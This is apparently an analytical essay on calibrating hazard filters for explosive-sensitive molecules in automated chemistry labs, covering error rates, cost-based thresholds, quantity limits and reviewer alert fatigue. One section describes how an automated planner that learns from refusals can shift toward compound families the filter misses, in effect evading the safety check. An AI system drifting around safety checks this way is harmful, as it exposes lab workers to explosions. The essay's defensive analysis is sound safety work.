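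Assuming a different share of hazards would change the number of misses proportionally far more than the number of false alarms. If only 0.1% of the molecules were sensitive, Yoshida's formula would miss two and wrongly flag about 4,300. At 10%, it would miss 186 and wrongly flag 3,800.

The error rates may be biased. At Merck, a positive Yoshida score usually leads to a falling-weight test, so compounds that raised no concern are probably scarce in a collection that requires both results. Many ordinary intermediates release little heat and would pass, which suggests that the true false-alarm rate is below 43%. The true miss rate may be higher than the measured one, because a sensitive compound with a negative score is less likely to get a falling-weight test and so may never have entered the collection.

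### Zero misses among 70 compounds

Pfizer's formula missed none of the 70 sensitive compounds, but that does not prove a miss rate of zero. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no misses among 70 compounds is

(1 − r)^70

This chance is still 5% when r is 4.2%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a laboratory can't rule out that Pfizer's formula would miss about four of the 100 sensitive molecules.

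Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut for this calculation to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. To show that a filter misses fewer than 1% of hazards, a laboratory would need to test it on about 300 sensitive compounds without a miss.

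The shortcut also assumes that the tested compounds are a fair sample of future ones. If Pfizer's chemists used some of the same compounds, such as the peptide coupling reagents, to draw their line, those compounds can't show how well it works on new ones.

### A threshold from two costs

Let p be the probability that a molecule is hazardous, C_miss the cost of approving a hazardous molecule, and C_block the cost of refusing a safe one. On average, approving the molecule costs p × C_miss and refusing it costs (1 − p) × C_block. Refusing is cheaper when

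p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If a missed hazard is a thousand times as bad as a blocked experiment, the filter should refuse any molecule with more than about a 0.1% chance of being hazardous. Nearly all the molecules it refuses will then be safe, which is the right result if the thousand-to-one ratio is right. Elkan makes the same point about a bank that declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The harms being compared need not be financial and can include wasted time or the severity of an illness.

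The formula needs trustworthy probabilities. According to an example from scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, a programmer can use the theoretical threshold without further tuning if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. If a model is calibrated, about 2% of the molecules it gives a 2% probability of being hazardous are hazardous. None of the sensitivity models published so far has passed a calibration test on drug intermediates. The scikit-learn example also mistakenly gives the threshold for costs of 1 and 5 as 1/5, but Elkan's formula gives 1/6.

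### Smaller amounts allow more chemistry

The bank loses more to fraud when the payment is larger, so it should refuse larger payments at a lower probability of fraud. With Elkan's illustrative costs, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. Likewise, the threshold for blocking a synthesis should fall as the amount of the compound grows. An explosion of 10 milligrams behind a shield may destroy a vial and take a morning to clean up, far less harm than an explosion of a gram would do.

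The next table applies this to the 10,000 molecules. A molecule that Yoshida's formula flags has a 1.9% chance of being sensitive, and one that passes has a 0.33% chance. The weights assigned to errors are invented, in units of one blocked experiment, and a laboratory would have to choose its own.

| Dry amount | Assumed cost of a miss | Threshold | Flagged molecule (1.9%) | Unflagged molecule (0.33%) |
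|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 10 | 9% | Approve | Approve |
| 100 mg | 100 | 1% | Stop | Approve |
| 1 g | 1,000 | 0.1% | Stop | Stop |

At 10 milligrams, the laboratory could make all 10,000 molecules, including the roughly 4,300 that the formula flags. At a gram, a pass from the formula is not enough to justify making a molecule. The formula changes the decision only at the amount in between, so limiting the quantity can help research more than a modest improvement in prediction.

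*A field guide to flow chemistry for synthetic organic chemists* describes a similar benefit from reactors in which chemicals react as they move through narrow tubing. Because the volume is small and conditions are well controlled, chemists can run hazardous reactions at relatively low risk, including some that are impossible in ordinary equipment. A missed hazard would therefore do less harm even though the molecule is the same, but this benefit is lost if the product then collects in a large flask.

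Instead of approving or refusing an experiment, the filter can send the molecule for testing. Suppose a test costs C_test and always gives the right answer. Testing has a lower expected cost than approving when p, the probability that the molecule is hazardous, is above C_test/C_miss, and a lower expected cost than refusing when p is below 1 − C_test/C_block. If a test costs a tenth as much as a blocked experiment, and a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a blocked experiment, the filter should send molecules for testing when p is between 0.01% and 90%, and refuse them outright only when p is higher. Real tests make mistakes, and the first few milligrams of a new compound must be made before they can be tested, so the laboratory still needs to set a quantity that it will make without a test result.

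Averages can also hide who is harmed by each error. A blocked experiment mostly sets back the project, whereas an explosion can injure a technician or student who may have had no say in the threshold. A laboratory can address this by setting a maximum risk of injury and using the formula only for plans below it.

### Why the safety specialists disagree

Process-safety groups that adjust their screening thresholds to miss no hazards have a good argument, because a flagged compound usually needs only one more test. Many companies would accept 83 unnecessary tests to find one compound that would have exploded when someone scraped it out of a dryer.

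AstraZeneca's complaint that the United Nations criteria are over-conservative concerns a much more expensive kind of flag, which leads to the formal explosives tests. According to Tickner and colleagues, most of the company's materials never reach that stage, so the complaint applies to a minority of compounds. They are also not arguing for taking more risks, and they repeat the adage that a process that cannot be carried out safely should not be carried out at all.

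These positions are compatible once the cost of follow-up testing is considered. A cautious threshold is justified when the follow-up test is cheap, and an expensive follow-up test justifies adding another cheap test before it. Neither case justifies having a robot discard every flagged molecule, because a flag would then cancel the whole experiment. Copying Pfizer's threshold without the follow-up test would keep the false alarms but remove the reason for tolerating them.

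Margelefsky wants to improve the predictor instead of moving the line. Moving the line reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, but adding a new variable can reduce both. For example, Merck's conservative regression caught as many hazards as the 800 J/g cut-off. At their false-alarm rates on compounds with known structures, the regression would flag about 6,000 of the 9,900 safe molecules, and the cut-off about 9,000. The regression is still unproven on new compounds, but no adjustment to Yoshida's two-variable line has come close to that reduction in false alarms.

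### What chemists have given up

How much harm a false alarm does depends on whether the chemist has another way to reach the goal. *Scalable Synthesis of a Masked Thiophenol as an Air-Stable, Odorless Intermediate* describes a case in which acting on a flag did the project no harm, even if the flag was a false alarm. Only Pfizer's formula had flagged the nitro-bearing salt. The team replaced it with an iodide salt that released 209 J/g instead of 856 and passed both formulas. The iodide also formed blockier crystals that were much easier to filter, and the team made it in 95% yield on a 100-gram scale.

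Chemists have developed more than 60 routes to the flu medicine Tamiflu, and most use azides, according to *Safe and highly efficient adaptation of potentially explosive azide chemistry* (Sagandira and Watts, 2019). Safety concerns led chemists to rule out most of these routes for large batches and develop azide-free ones, although the azide routes were better in most instances. Roche's industrial process uses azides, but the company developed it with a firm that specialises in them. An organisation with the right expertise can therefore routinely use chemistry that would be too dangerous for others.

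Sagandira and Watts ran one azide step in a flow reactor that held 19 microlitres, so it contained less than a milligram of the azide at any moment. They were arguing for flow chemistry, so they may stress the drawbacks of batches. Still, their example shows how different equipment can allow a route that a limit on batch size would rule out.

Green and colleagues report that industry often avoids diazo compounds, although academic chemists use them widely. *The Rise of Hazard Chemistry in Drug Development*, in the trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing, says that companies do not always consider hazardous routes early in development, even though these can take fewer steps and cost less. Yet the manufacturer Axplora reports in *Energetic chemistry* that it uses more than 400 tons of azides a year, for over 20 drug ingredients. A filter that refused every azide would block a good deal of pharmaceutical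 chemistry already in use.

None of these sources reports how many useful molecules went unmade because of a false alarm. Azides and diazo compounds are hazardous as a class, so some of the avoidance was wise. Several sources come from people who sell or promote ways of handling such compounds. The sources show that C_block can be large but give no typical value.

### What missed or ignored checks have cost

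Accidents give a rough idea of C_miss. The explosion at Optima Belle, where nobody had tried the drying on a small scale, killed one person and caused an estimated $33.1 million in property damage. At Texas Tech, where a student lost three fingers, even a correct threshold would not have helped, because no system compared the planned amount with the limit.

Talpade and colleagues note that the US Chemical Safety Board has seen more frequent laboratory accidents and injuries. The cause could be more dangerous work, more work in total, or better reporting. Without a count of the experiments that ended safely, a laboratory can't calculate the probability it needs for the threshold from accident reports. The reports are more useful for estimating how bad the consequences can be.

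### When reviewers stop reading

A filter that escalates thousands of molecules relies on people to read the alerts. At five minutes each, the 4,300 Yoshida alerts would take one reviewer about nine working weeks. All but one in every 53 alerts flag harmless molecules. Reviewers may start to approve molecules by reflex, a problem known in medicine as alert fatigue.

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors about drugs that interact badly. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found that clinicians overrode about 80% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90%, and only five of the studies examined patient outcomes.

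A high override rate doesn't by itself prove fatigue, since doctors may be right to ignore most of the alerts. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition of alert fatigue. They describe a hospital study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. The doctors may have underestimated the danger those alerts warned about, and were not necessarily tired of alerts in general. Fewer, more specific alerts can help with fatigue. But if people misjudge the danger, the alerts need to explain it better, and cutting their number could hide real hazards.

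Software developers who supervise AI agents offer a closer parallel. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so more useful evidence comes from a test on dangerous commands, described in an article on the change by the website Hyrax. People blocked 143 of 1,053 commands, or 14%, while an automatic classifier blocked 89%. The human rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the classifier, and judging a command is different from judging a molecule, but the decline over a session is a warning to any laboratory that plans to rely on a single reviewer, who may tire.

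Reviewer fatigue can make a more cautious rule less safe. If reviewers wrongly clear 5% of the real hazards that Yoshida's formula flags, the laboratory misses 23 hazards, 19 that the formula did not flag and four that the reviewers cleared. Pfizer's formula flags all 100 hazards but produces almost twice as many alerts. If the extra work tires reviewers so much that they wrongly clear more than 23% of those hazards, the laboratory would miss fewer with Yoshida's formula.

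Some drug companies have tried to limit how many warnings chemists see. *Pharmaceutical industry best practices in lessons learned* (Sayle, 2017) describes Casandra, a program that checks reactions as chemists enter them in an electronic notebook. It may warn a chemist about an environmentally unfriendly solvent only once a month, and about laboratory certification only once a year. A log records who has seen each alert. Certain warnings also go to a supervisor, and a few go to the site manager or a review board.

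Suppressing repeated alerts is sensible for a policy reminder but risky for an explosion hazard, because each new molecule needs its own assessment. It is better to reduce explosion alerts according to the quantity of material. NextMove Software, which makes Casandra, says a laboratory can combine conditions such as the number of functional groups and the amount of material. A filter could then log a single nitro group without an alert at 10 milligrams, but alert a person at one gram.

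Escalating a whole plan to a chemist, instead of each molecule in it, may also help. According to Hyrax, the coding agent's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Plans may contain more to object to, but people also seem to read them more carefully. A chemist who sees the molecule, the amount, the drying step and the proposed alternative on one page can make an informed decision.

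### How automated search multiplies and selects errors

An automated laboratory runs so many experiments that rare errors become likely. If a share b of the molecules is hazardous and the filter misses a share r of those, the chance of at least one missed hazard among N molecules is

1 − (1 − b r)^N

If 1% of molecules are hazardous and the filter misses 1% of those, a chemist who makes 100 molecules has about a 1% chance of making at least one hazard that the filter missed, while a robot that makes 10,000 has a 63% chance. Reducing the robot's chance to 5% would require a filter that misses only about one hazard in 2,000. By the rule of three, showing such a rate with 95% confidence would mean testing the filter on about 6,000 sensitive compounds without a miss, and Margelefsky's collection has 70. A large automated laboratory should therefore expect some misses and keep each batch small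 enough that the laboratory can survive one.

The formula treats the misses as independent, but a planner often makes hundreds of close relatives of one promising compound. If the filter wrongly passes the first, it will probably pass the rest for the same reason. The average number of misses stays the same, but they come in clusters, so a long run without trouble is weaker evidence that the filter works than it seems.

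The planner's search can also change which molecules reach the robot. Suppose the robot has time for 10,000 experiments and the planner replaces each refused molecule with another. At the rates for Yoshida's formula, the planner has to propose about 17,500 molecules to fill the schedule, and 33 missed hazards reach the robot, compared with 19 if refused molecules are not replaced. This increase occurs even if the planner doesn't adjust its proposals in response to refusals.

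A planner that does learn can make the problem much worse. If 1% of its first 10,000 proposals belong to a family whose energetic group the filter does not recognise, and a fifth of that family is dangerous, 20 dangerous molecules pass. The filter keeps rejecting similar compounds with recognised groups, so the planner shifts towards the family that gets through. If that family grows to 30% of the next 10,000 proposals, 600 dangerous molecules pass the same filter. This shift can happen without any intent to evade the filter if the planner favours proposals that lead to completed experiments.

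Elkan's correction for a new share of hazards does not solve this, because it assumes that the hazardous molecules in the laboratory are of the same kinds as those in the original data and differ only in number. Selection breaks that assumption by filling the queue with the hazards that the filter misses most often. A miss rate measured before the campaign can therefore be far too low by the end.

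The effect will vary in strength. A planner that learns to avoid refused structures will also avoid many real hazards, which is part of the filter's purpose. A planner choosing solvents or catalysts for one ordinary product may have little opportunity to drift towards energetic compounds. The danger is greatest when molecules with the target property tend to contain an energetic group, or when the filter misses a whole family of hazardous compounds.

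A laboratory can reduce the effect by giving the planner a reason and a safer alternative for each refusal, but no numerical hazard score that it could optimise against. The filter should also keep a record of refusals. If a molecule passes after several closely related molecules have failed, the filter should escalate it to the reviewer along with the whole series. A second check can also help if it works differently from the first and its results are not fed back to the planner.

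### Measuring a laboratory's own error rates

Published error rates describe other people's compounds, so a laboratory needs to measure its own rates. It can most easily start with the flagged molecules it later tests. If 60 flagged compounds get a falling-weight test and 57 prove insensitive, about 95% of those flags are false alarms. The laboratory can sort the results by the rule that raised each flag and relax a rule that is nearly always wrong, but only for the amounts and forms it has tested. Tickner and colleagues warn that a test result is valid only for material of comparable purity, with similar impurities.

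The filter's false-alarm rate is the share of all safe molecules that it flags, which is different from the 95%. To calculate that rate, the laboratory also has to count the safe molecules that passed. A laboratory that tests only flagged compounds can't learn from those tests which hazards the filter missed, and it could go for years without discovering one.

The laboratory therefore needs to test a large random sample of the molecules that passed the filter. In the example, about 5,700 molecules pass Yoshida's formula. If the laboratory tests 300 of them and finds no sensitive ones, the upper limit on the share of passing molecules that are sensitive is 1%, which still allows about 57 misses.

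Testing more of the doubtful cases makes better use of the effort. The laboratory can divide the passed molecules into groups, such as those with an energetic group and those without, and sample the first more heavily. The estimated number of misses is then

misses ≈ Σ N k / n

where N is the number of passed molecules in each group, n is the number tested and k is the number found to be sensitive. If 500 passed molecules have an energetic group, and two of the 100 tested are sensitive, the estimate for that group is ten. The laboratory should still test some molecules from the group that looks safe, because a missing search pattern would put its misses there. It should also draw samples throughout a campaign, and report the later ones separately, to catch any drift in what the planner proposes.

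The falling-weight test needs far more material than a robot usually makes, so a laboratory can run DSC first and save the falling-weight test for compounds that release a lot of heat. Companies can also pool their results, as they did for Margelefsky's collection, if they first agree on what counts as a positive test.

The reviewers need testing as well. A laboratory can add plans for known hazardous structures to the escalated plans, lock the robot so that it can't run them, and count how many the reviewers catch. Ray and colleagues recommend defining alert fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The laboratory therefore has to measure the baseline while the system is new and the reviewers are still reading every alert.
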